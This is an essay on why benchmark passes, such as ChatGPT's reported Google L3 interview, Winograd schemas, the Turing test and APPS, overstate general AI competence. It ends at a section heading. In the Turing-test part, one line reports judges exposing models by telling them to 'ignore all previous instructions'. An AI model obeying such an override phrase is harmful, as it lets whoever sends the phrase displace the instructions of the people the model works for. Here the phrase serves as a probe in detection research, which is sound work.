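# Benchmark saturation and the coding-interview fallacy: when passing a test does not show general competence

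## How a test score supports a claim about ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of what people want to know about a system, such as whether it could do a job, is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually use a benchmark score as a proxy. Several times since the 1990s, an AI system has reached a score that people had treated as a sign of general ability, but has turned out to lack much of the wider competence they expected. One form of this mistake is to infer that a system can do a job, or is generally able, because it passes a test that predicts this in people. It has no established name, so "coding-interview fallacy" is used here as a descriptive label.

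One clear example dates from January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) described internal comparisons between ChatGPT and LaMDA, Google's own conversational model. Somebody wrote in one document, "Amazingly ChatGPT gets hired at L3 when interviewed for a coding position." L3 is Google's entry grade for software engineers, and according to Business Insider it usually goes to new graduates and people in their first coding job.

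That one line was the only public evidence. CNBC did not report the interview questions, a transcript, the number of attempts or who judged the answers, and it noted that the document did not indicate whether LaMDA would have done as well. Google did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. It isn't clear whether anyone ran a full interview or just pasted in a few questions. The comparisons CNBC saw also included a riddle: three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the children's fathers come in. How many people are in the room? ChatGPT answered five, while LaMDA gave the correct answer, seven.

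The story grew as other outlets repeated it. PC Magazine, quoted at the start of Slashdot's *ChatGPT Passes Google's Coding Interview, Answers Question About More Possible Layoffs*, wrote that Google had fed interview questions to ChatGPT and determined from the answers that it would be hired. This turned an anonymous employee's remark into a finding by the company. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Passes a Coding Exam* called the chatbot "apparently smart enough to get hired by Google" and mentioned other testers who were left worried about programmers' jobs. A Vulcan Post columnist conceded that ChatGPT could not really take the teamwork part of the interview, but thought this mattered little because most of the job is coding. The job site Dice says that, besides writing code, an L3 engineer reviews other people's code, takes part in design reviews, contributes to documentation and fixes bugs.

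Written out, the inference runs roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT's answers would pass Google's coding interview for an L3 post.
2. People who pass that interview can usually do an L3 engineer's job.
3. Whatever makes the interview a good predictor in people also holds for ChatGPT.
4. So ChatGPT can probably do an L3 engineer's job.
5. An engineer's job draws on so many abilities that anything able to do it is generally able.
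6. So ChatGPT is probably generally able.

Much of the 2023 commentary stopped around step 4, but claims about general AI depend on the further step to 6. Premise 1 had little evidence behind it at the time, though it has become easy to grant for later models (OpenAI has since tested its systems on its own interview questions). Premise 5 is open to dispute because "generally able" can mean many things. Most of the argument's problems come from premise 3, which people who make the argument hardly ever state.

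### Why hiring tests work on people

Premise 2 has a large literature behind it. Industrial psychologists express the validity of a hiring test as a correlation between test scores and job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reexamined the calculations and concluded that the true relationships are considerably weaker.

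Their objection concerns a correction for what statisticians call range restriction. If an employer hires only the high scorers, the people whose performance it can later observe have a narrower spread of scores than the applicants had, and a narrower spread shrinks the correlation. Researchers therefore adjust the figure upwards. The adjustment makes sense for studies that test applicants and follow up the ones who got the job. About 80% of the studies, however, tested people who already worked for the employer, and whom it had almost never hired on the test in question. Their scores had hardly narrowed at all, yet earlier summaries applied the large correction to them too. A follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new estimates side by side. Some of them are:

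| Hiring test | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Level that about nine settings in ten exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

A structured interview puts the same questions to every candidate and marks the answers by a common scheme. A work sample has candidates do a piece of the job. Coding interviews have no row in the table, but they look most like a work sample, with some of the structured interview mixed in if the interviewers are disciplined, so a correlation between .3 and .4 seems a fair guess. That is useful to an employer but far from certain, since even a correlation of .42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance. The last column shows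 that the same kind of test predicts performance much better in some workplaces than in others. Some industrial psychologists think the revision is premature, mainly for mental ability tests, but even the older, higher figures leave most of the variation in performance unexplained.

Sackett and colleagues use an old distinction between samples and signs. A test can sample the behaviour that the job requires, or it can look for a sign of some underlying attribute, such as intelligence, that the employer believes the job needs. On average, tests closer to samples predict job performance better. A coding interview samples one thing engineers do, writing a short program to a clear specification. For the rest of the job it can only be a sign. An hour at a whiteboard does not test whether someone can find their way around a large body of old code, work out what a vague request means, or remember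 what the team agreed a few days earlier.

An employer can leave those abilities untested because the candidates are people. They can hold a conversation, remember last week and notice when something looks wrong, and those who can solve the puzzle have mostly picked up other skills while learning how. Most validity studies used current employees, so the correlations describe differences among people who already had the untested abilities and were doing the work. A correlation of .42 therefore can't be used to predict the job performance of a candidate that can write the program but lacks many of the abilities the other candidates share. ChatGPT was such a candidate in January 2023, when CNBC observed that it could not include recent events in its answers, as a human colleague normally could.

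Sackett and colleagues, writing about human applicants, observe that study and practice improve scores on work samples and knowledge tests more readily than scores on measures of stable traits. They count this as an advantage, because an employer can tell a rejected candidate what to work on. But it makes a pass harder to interpret when the candidate is an AI system whose developers can train it on any number of interview problems.

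### How far a pass should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Let G stand for "this system is generally competent". Then

```
                          P(pass | G) × P(G)
P(G | pass) = -------------------------------------------------
              P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)
```

Suppose that 10% of candidates are generally competent and that 90% of the competent ones pass a test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are competent and 90 of those pass. The probability that a passing candidate is competent depends on how many of the other 900 also pass. If 10% of them do, that adds 90 passes, so half of the 180 candidates who pass are competent, and a pass raises the probability of competence from 10% to 50%. If 80% of them do, that adds 720 passes, so only 90 of the 810 candidates who pass are competent, and a pass raises the probability only to about 11%.

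The questions and the pass rate among competent test-takers are the same in both cases. Only the pass rate among the others differs, and training on the type of test raises that rate. This effect is limited in people because practice takes effort and teaches some programming along the way, though someone can still practice interview problems for three months and pass an interview they would otherwise have failed. A developer can train a model on more of these problems than any applicant will ever see, and the model's ability to review a colleague's design may not improve at the same pace.

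These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured how often systems that are not generally competent pass Google's interview, and people who disagree about what a benchmark result means are often disagreeing about that rate without saying so. But whatever the rate, a pass is some evidence of competence as long as competent systems pass more often than others. Treating it as no evidence is therefore also a mistake, and a large one when few of the other systems would pass. Even when a pass is only weak evidence of competence, a failure can still be informative. In the 80% case, failing cuts the probability of competence from 10% to about 5%.

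How well a test score supports a claim also depends on the claim. Passing a test made of new problems is strong evidence that a system can write a correct short program when asked, however it acquired the skill. The mistake is to treat the same result as if it also showed that the system is generally competent.

### Validity, contamination and targets

Psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone tested language models. They distinguish a test score from the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when a construct such as intelligence or anxiety has no direct measurement to compare the test with, the evidence has to come from a set of related predictions. If the score measures the construct, it should correlate with certain other behaviours, rise under certain conditions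 and stay the same under others, and investigators can check whether it does. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later described two ways in which a test can fall short. It can cover too little of the construct, or factors unrelated to the construct can affect the score. Google's interview is vulnerable to both problems when used to test a chatbot's engineering ability. It leaves out most of the job, and a system might do well on the questions because its training data included them.

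AI researchers use the term contamination when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Balloccu and colleagues estimating that the OpenAI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples. It also cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions far more accurately than they should have if the questions were new to them. In a subtler case, a model may never have seen a given item but still have trained on thousands of the same kind. Its score is then legitimate, but it supports a narrower claim about ability than a person's score would.

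Scoring conventions can also affect a result. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. Both figures accurately describe the same model. The higher one is useful to a programmer who can automatically check which of the ten programs works, but much less useful to someone who has to pick one by eye. The line in Google's document does not indicate how many attempts ChatGPT had.

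The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In the example above, a developer who optimised for the benchmark would raise the pass rate of systems that lack the wider ability, so the same score would become weaker evidence of that ability.

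### When a benchmark stops telling systems apart

Scores on a popular benchmark tend to rise until the benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best systems, a state called saturation. People have used the word loosely, sometimes to mean that a model has matched human performance. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still score higher.

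They turn this into an index between 0 and 1. Here s₁ is the best score on a benchmark, s₅ is the fifth best, and n is the number of test items.

```
n_eff  =  √n
SE     =  √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff  +  s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )
R      =  (s₁ − s₅) / SE
index  =  exp(−R²)
```

SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance, and R is the actual gap divided by SE. When R is small, the index is close to 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five models in the data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The estimated SE is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which falls in the "very high" band that starts at 0.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the top five models' scores span 11.4 points and the index is 0.22.

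Across 60 text benchmarks, most of them drawn from developers' own technical reports, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The formula replaces n with its square root so that the result won't depend too heavily on test size. This makes the noise look much larger than it would under ordinary sampling theory, so the textbook formula could only lower the count of 29. For example, the same MATH-500 scores give an index of about 0.14, in the "low" band, when n is the full 500 items. The index also reflects only the spread of scores, not how high they are. LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly refresh its questions, gets 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which the study describes as stagnation. It is therefore safer to say that nearly half of these benchmarks no longer clearly separate the leading models than to say that nearly half are solved.

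The study appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and in a revised version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Both versions give the same count of 29. The revision adds a separate hypothesis about templated test items, bringing the total from five to six, and includes worked examples that make the index easy to check. Its main result is that a benchmark's age and test-set size have the most consistent association with saturation, while answer format and templating show no strong effect after adjusting for other factors. The conference slides, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), highlight the negative findings. Neither keeping test questions private nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice prevents saturation. Multilingual benchmarks look more durable only because they are younger, and a benchmark's popularity does not help explain saturation once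 age is in the model.

The age effect is modest in the raw data. In the preprint, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. Part of the size effect follows from the formula, because a larger n reduces the noise and so lowers the index. Only 8 of the 60 benchmarks kept their test data private, which is too few to rule out a real benefit from doing so, but those 8 suggest that leaked answers can't be the whole explanation for saturation. The preprint also reported that expert-written benchmarks take longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones are older on average, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

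Age in years may be a poor guide, given how quickly the hardest tests now become saturated. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). The corrections could not plausibly account for a rise of that size, but they show that even a carefully built benchmark can contain many faulty items while people are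 already quoting its scores.

Whether a benchmark still ranks the best systems is separate from whether it ever measured what people said it measured. Every competent driver passes a driving test, so the test is useless for ranking them, but a pass still shows that someone can drive. Akhtar and colleagues accept that if a benchmark is valid, top scores converging near its ceiling may simply mean that the models have mastered the task. Conversely, a benchmark could go on separating the leading models for years while mostly measuring how much each developer had trained on that sort of problem. The worst case, in Akhtar and Reuel's view, is a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, because it gives false confidence that the capability question is closed. This case may not be rare, since 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, and those 40 were more often saturated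 than the rest, though they were also older. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from repairs to real software, has had problems with both saturation and validity.

The question of how chatbots ranked hardly arose for Google's interview in 2023, since nobody outside the company knew how any other chatbot would have done on it. People disagreed about what a pass meant, and harder interview questions would not have settled that.

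## Chess, the Winograd Schema Challenge and the Turing test

AI researchers have long proposed tests that they thought only a generally intelligent machine could pass. Chess was an early favourite. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote a chess program called NSS in the late 1950s, called chess the intellectual game par excellence in their 1958 article *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. They wrote that someone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

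This was a reasonable view given the computers of the day. A program could in principle choose a move by looking at every way the game might continue, but there are far too many continuations. According to the Computer History Museum, researchers saw very early that such brute-force search would not work on their hardware. Claude Shannon noted that a program could use human knowledge of the game to discard most lines quickly. Newell and Simon proposed heuristics, rules of thumb like those people use. If a machine could win only by judging which few moves deserved attention, winning looked like a sign of intelligence, but this argument assumed that no other method would become practical.

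### Deep Blue

In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. Forty years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, largely by searching through possible moves.

The underlying procedure, minimax, was already in Shannon's work on computer chess. The program goes through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, down to some limit. It gives each final position p a score E(p), then works backwards on the assumption that each side picks the move that suits it best:

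```
V(p) = E(p)                              if p is at the search limit
V(p) = the highest V(q) one move away    if the machine is to move
V(p) = the lowest V(q) one move away     if the opponent is to move
```

A technique called alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. Suppose the machine has found that move A is worth +1, and the first reply it examines to move B leaves it at −2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −2, and the machine can skip all other replies to B without missing a better move.

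Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credit its success to several things besides raw speed. It searched some lines further than others, used a complex evaluation function and drew on a database of grandmaster games. But its speed was also remarkable, with its custom chess chips together examining roughly 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, says there were 480 of these chips and that they provided most of the computing power. Each had circuits for generating moves, detecting repeated positions and scoring a position. The designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, along with terms to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. One of Hsu's goals in designing an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if someone made an existing class of chess machine a thousand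 times faster.

Very little of this was useful outside chess. The move generator could produce only chess moves, and the evaluation terms described features such as pawns and king safety. Minimax is more general, but someone has to supply the legal moves and a way of scoring positions, which nobody can do for a task like answering a letter. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observed that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves, so even a game with many more plausible moves at each turn would be a problem. Deep Blue could not read a sentence, and it relied on its engineers to find its mistakes and improve its play.

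Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that people never believed checkers, chess and go were essential to building an intelligent agent, since most humans do not excel at these games and are no less intelligent for it. The point about most humans is a good one, and could have been made in 1958. The claim about what people believed is hard to reconcile with what Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote.

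### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a task that nearly everybody can do, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two, and the change switches what a pronoun refers to. In Levesque's best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

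Readers resolve the pronoun without noticing, but they seem to need to know that an object may fail to fit because it is too big or because its container is too small. Other schemas draw on knowledge of gratitude, stacked sacks or how city councils feel about violence. Levesque and his collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern believed that a program able to reason with such varied knowledge would also know much more, and would have some way of learning still more.

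The changed word was meant to block statistical shortcuts. Suppose a program always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, or the one that appears more often in print. Neither rule depends on the changed word, so each gives the same answer to both sentences and gets exactly one of them right. The examiner draws one sentence from each pair at random, so any such rule has an expected score of 50%, the same as guessing.

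This protects only against clues outside the changed word. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", the word "fast" gives away the answer because it often occurs with "racecar" in text. Levesque's rules excluded such sentences, but the writers had to spot them by eye and missed some. Trichelair and colleagues later found that simple word associations were enough to resolve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, WSC273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker must get "it" repaired, which suggests the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

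Several researchers doubted the test from the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would produce clever brute-force techniques for this one type of sentence and no understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could crack it, given the right resources. Vid Kocijan was indeed a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. The 2022 retrospective, which Kocijan wrote with co-authors including Davis and Morgenstern, combines the views of people who designed the test and one who helped to beat it.

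For some years it looked as though the doubters had worried too much. Then scores rose from near chance to near human level in under two years:

| Date | System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in a public contest | 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from existing texts | 58% |
| 2018 | Systems based on BERT, a language model | WNLI, schemas recast as true-or-false questions | No better than always giving the commoner answer |
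| May 2019 | Language model adapted by Kocijan's group | WSC273 | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on 40,000 similar problems | WSC273 | 90.1% |

People score about 95%. The rows do not all use the same questions, but no plausible difference in difficulty explains a rise this large. Researchers had changed their method. They first trained a large neural network on huge amounts of text, then trained it further on pronoun problems, a step called fine-tuning. The test's designers had never meant anyone to do the fine-tuning. They saw no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas, because the schemas were supposed to check programs that could already handle pronouns.

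### What WinoGrande exposed

The last row comes from *WinoGrande* (2019), in which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had acquired common sense or had found patterns in the questions. They paid crowd workers to write new sentence pairs and kept the questions that other workers found clear and could not answer by simple word association. They then removed those that a computer could answer suspiciously easily.

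For the last step, the researchers wrote an algorithm called AfLite. They first fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa, a neural network, on 6,000 questions, which they then set aside. They used this model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. On each pass, AfLite trains 64 very simple classifiers on the embeddings of random samples of 10,000 questions and has them predict the answers to the rest. A question becomes a candidate for removal if at least three-quarters of the predictions for it are right, and AfLite deletes the 500 easiest candidates. It stops when fewer than 500 questions qualify. This process reduced about 47,000 questions to 12,282.

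The deleted questions contained patterns that are hard to see one sentence at a time. In one question, a monkey loved playing with some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can answer correctly without knowing anything about monkeys or toys by matching the tone of the words, since "loved" and "exciting" are both positive and "ignored" is negative. This also works when "exciting" becomes "dull", so a shortcut can solve both questions in a pair, which the twin design was supposed to prevent. Filtering on individual words did little to remove such patterns. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how differently RoBERTa represented questions whose answer was the first option and those whose answer was the second. The difference was 2.53 on their scale before filtering, 2.42 after a filter based on word statistics and 0.12 after AfLite.

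On the filtered set, the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94%. These scores are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they appear, because AfLite used RoBERTa's own representations to decide which questions were too easy. The filtering therefore partly explains RoBERTa's low scores on the remaining questions, and some deleted questions may have been easy because the model had the relevant knowledge. About a third of the remaining questions also no longer have a twin, which was part of the original design, and Kocijan and colleagues say that many of the rest do not come close to meeting Levesque's rules.

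The simplest kind of shortcut doesn't explain the 90% on the older test either. A program that got all 37 of Trichelair's associative sentences right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%. The rest must have come from subtler patterns, from knowledge absorbed from text, or from both, and nobody has cleanly separated the two. In a 2021 study, Elazar and colleagues changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove what they saw as unfair help, and the models' scores fell significantly. But they looked only at fine-tuned models. GPT-4 later reached 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), so a model can score high without heavy training on this type of question.

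Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the Winograd Schema Challenge met its goals of being easy for people and easy for researchers to mark, but not its third goal of being an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Their main reason is that a model can answer correctly but be unable to do closely related tasks. Models that picked the right noun often could not give the correct reason, or even choose it from a list. The facts behind the trophy sentence also apply to planning how to load a container or programming a robot to load one, but a model fine-tuned to resolve pronouns might not be able to use them for either task. The questions also covered a narrow range of topics. Only one schema dealt with what people know about other people's beliefs, and none dealt with ethical choices.

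Some of what they say about the systems, such as that language models often give nonsensical answers, describes models up to about ChatGPT's release and is weak evidence about those of 2026. Their criticism of the test does not depend on these claims. The test's designers had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve the pronoun, a machine would have to as well. Newell, Shaw and Simon had made much the same assumption about chess.

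### The Turing test

Levesque had offered his schemas as a replacement for the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be a woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute conversation and 70% figure people often quote as the pass mark come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

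The argument for treating the imitation game as a test of general intelligence is that an interrogator can ask about anything. Turing thought a machine would have to imitate people in almost any subject they can discuss in writing. There is no fixed list of questions to memorise, and an interrogator who suspects a weakness can keep asking about it.

In practice, interrogators were easier to fool than this suggests. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the winner of the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest that began in 1991, as a mindless program that misled judges partly by imitating human typing errors. Results like this were one reason Levesque wanted a test that didn't involve conversation.

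The best modern evidence comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who began with a version of the test in which each judge talked to a single partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges in that version can call every partner human, or none, whereas Turing's three-party game makes them choose which of two partners is human. In the three-party game, judges had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

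Jones and Bergen (2025) reported results for the three-party game in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge had five minutes to question a person and an AI system on a split screen, then said which was human, how confident they were and why. Participants played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages.

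The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The basic one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt also instructed it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models in a separate pilot study. The figures below show how often judges picked the AI system as the human:

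| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In the study, a model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate expected if judges were guessing. This is a lenient standard when there are few games. For example, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won only 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, which was not significantly below 50%. The headline result doesn't depend on this leniency, because GPT-4.5 with the persona had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups. Its 73% win rate means that judges picked up on some difference between the model and the person but usually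 drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The judges' questions help to explain why. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed opinions, emotions or humour in 50%, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were also among the more accurate, because a model can pass as an ordinary person only if its answers show much less knowledge than it has.

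### Longer games and other replications

Five minutes is short, so the published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds an experiment with 15-minute conversations, using 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports that judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% could come from the longer conversations or from the change of model. LLaMa allows a closer comparison. Its 56% matches its earlier overall figure, but that figure included undergraduates. Among Prolific workers alone it had scored 65%, so the extra time may have helped judges somewhat, though not enough to identify it reliably.

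*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), an independent experiment in Finland, also reports a pass. Participants from Tampere University's database played an online game in May 2026. Each judge put written questions to a person and a language model, and had to complete at least three rounds before giving a final verdict.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), by contrast, reports that GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-party game that had no time limit and followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible. The paper suggests that the result might generalise to other language models, and that such a test might not be worth repeating for several more generations. This doesn't conflict with the GPT-4.5 result, because GPT-4-Turbo is an older model. But nobody appears to have shown that a current model would pass under unlimited questioning by experts who know what to look for.

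Jones and Bergen say that current systems can imitate people effectively in short interactions, which matters for fraud and misinformation, and that the result raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He adds that the models could seem human when told how, but were much worse at working out how on their own. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass casual versions of the Turing test, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

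### Comparing the three targets

Deep Blue's victory was excellent evidence that it could play chess but not that it had general intelligence, as anyone could confirm by giving it a different task. The systems that passed the other two tests were much broader. Researchers could fine-tune RoBERTa for many language tasks, and GPT-4.5 could chat, write programs and explain tax law. But their test scores were weak evidence of that breadth. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time under one set of instructions and 73% under another that told it to use slang, though its underlying knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. A measure of general ability should not double because of such a change.

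The tests also differ in what failing them shows. Most intelligent people would lose to a chess champion, so losing at chess is hardly evidence against general intelligence. People rarely fail Winograd schemas, so a system that scored 50% on them in 2016 clearly lacked something people have. Failing the Turing test may only mean that the system is too knowledgeable or too polite. Real people can fail it too. In 73% of the games that paired a person with GPT-4.5 using its persona, the interrogator mistook the person for the machine.

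The two later results still had some significance. The Winograd scores rose because researchers had begun to train large networks on vast amounts of text, and the same approach later produced systems that write software and answer medical questions. Someone who said in 2019 that the jump reflected a widely useful method would have been right, even though the 90% score could not establish it. This history encourages the complaint that critics change the standard each time a machine meets it. Even so, forecasters went on to include both Winograd schemas and a Turing test among their criteria for general AI.

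## Interview-level programming problems as a sign of general AI

Forecasters also included programming problems in their definitions of general AI, taken from the APPS benchmark (Automated Programming Progress Standard). Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced APPS in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) to test language models roughly as employers test programmers, by giving them a problem in ordinary English and running the code they write. They thought a high score would indicate that a model could use programming techniques flexibly, follow instructions and understand what people intend, which is a broad claim but well short of a claim to general intelligence.

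### How APPS works

The benchmark contains 10,000 problems from public websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. Half are for training and half for testing. The 5,000 test problems have three levels:

- **Introductory** (1,000 problems): most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve these without a complicated algorithm. One example is counting the vowels in a piece of text.
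- **Interview** (3,000 problems): these are about as hard as the questions in technical job interviews, and may involve data structures such as trees or graphs.
- **Competition** (1,000 problems): these match the most advanced school and university contests.

The levels come from the websites' own difficulty ratings. For example, a Kattis problem counts as interview level if its rating is between 3 and 5. "Interview" therefore describes how hard a problem is, and doesn't mean that any employer has used the problem.

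One interview-level problem concerns a row of barrels that hold different amounts of water. You can pour any amount from one barrel into another, but only k times. How large can you make the difference between the fullest barrel and the emptiest?

A single pour can empty a barrel, so the lowest amount can always be zero. The remaining task is to fill one barrel as much as possible. Each pour can add the whole contents of one other barrel, so the best plan is to pour the k next-fullest barrels into the fullest. The answer is the sum of the k + 1 largest amounts. For four barrels of 5 litres each and one pour, it is 10. A program that sorts the amounts and adds up the largest ones takes only a few lines of Python. The main difficulty is seeing that the order of the barrels and the option of partial pours don't matter. The problem statement contains everything a solver needs, and a computer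 can check the answer almost instantly.

APPS scores a program by running it on test cases, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. Contest problems usually include a few examples in the statement and keep the other tests hidden. The APPS test problems have about 21 tests each on average. Let P be the number of problems, C(p) the number of tests for problem p, and pass(p,c) equal to 1 if the program passes test c and 0 if it fails. APPS then has two measures:

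```
test-case average = (1/P) × Σ over p of [ (1/C(p)) × Σ over c of pass(p,c) ]
strict accuracy   = (1/P) × Σ over p of [ product over c of pass(p,c) ]
```

The product is 1 only if the program passes every test. Suppose a model attempts two problems with ten tests each, and its programs pass all ten tests on one problem and five on the other. Its test-case average is 75% and its strict accuracy is 50%. The average helped researchers see progress while models were weak, but a program that gives wrong answers half the time is of little use.

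The first models were very weak. The table shows their scores with one attempt per problem:

| Model | Strict, introductory | Strict, interview | Strict, competition | Test-case average, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0.00% | 9.11% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% | 9.85% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.65% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% | not reported |

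GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 problems, and about 59% of its introductory programs contained syntax errors, which stop a program from running. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3 and Codex because the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on the APPS training problems. Codex got only one example from each problem as a hint about format, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

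### Wrong programs that pass

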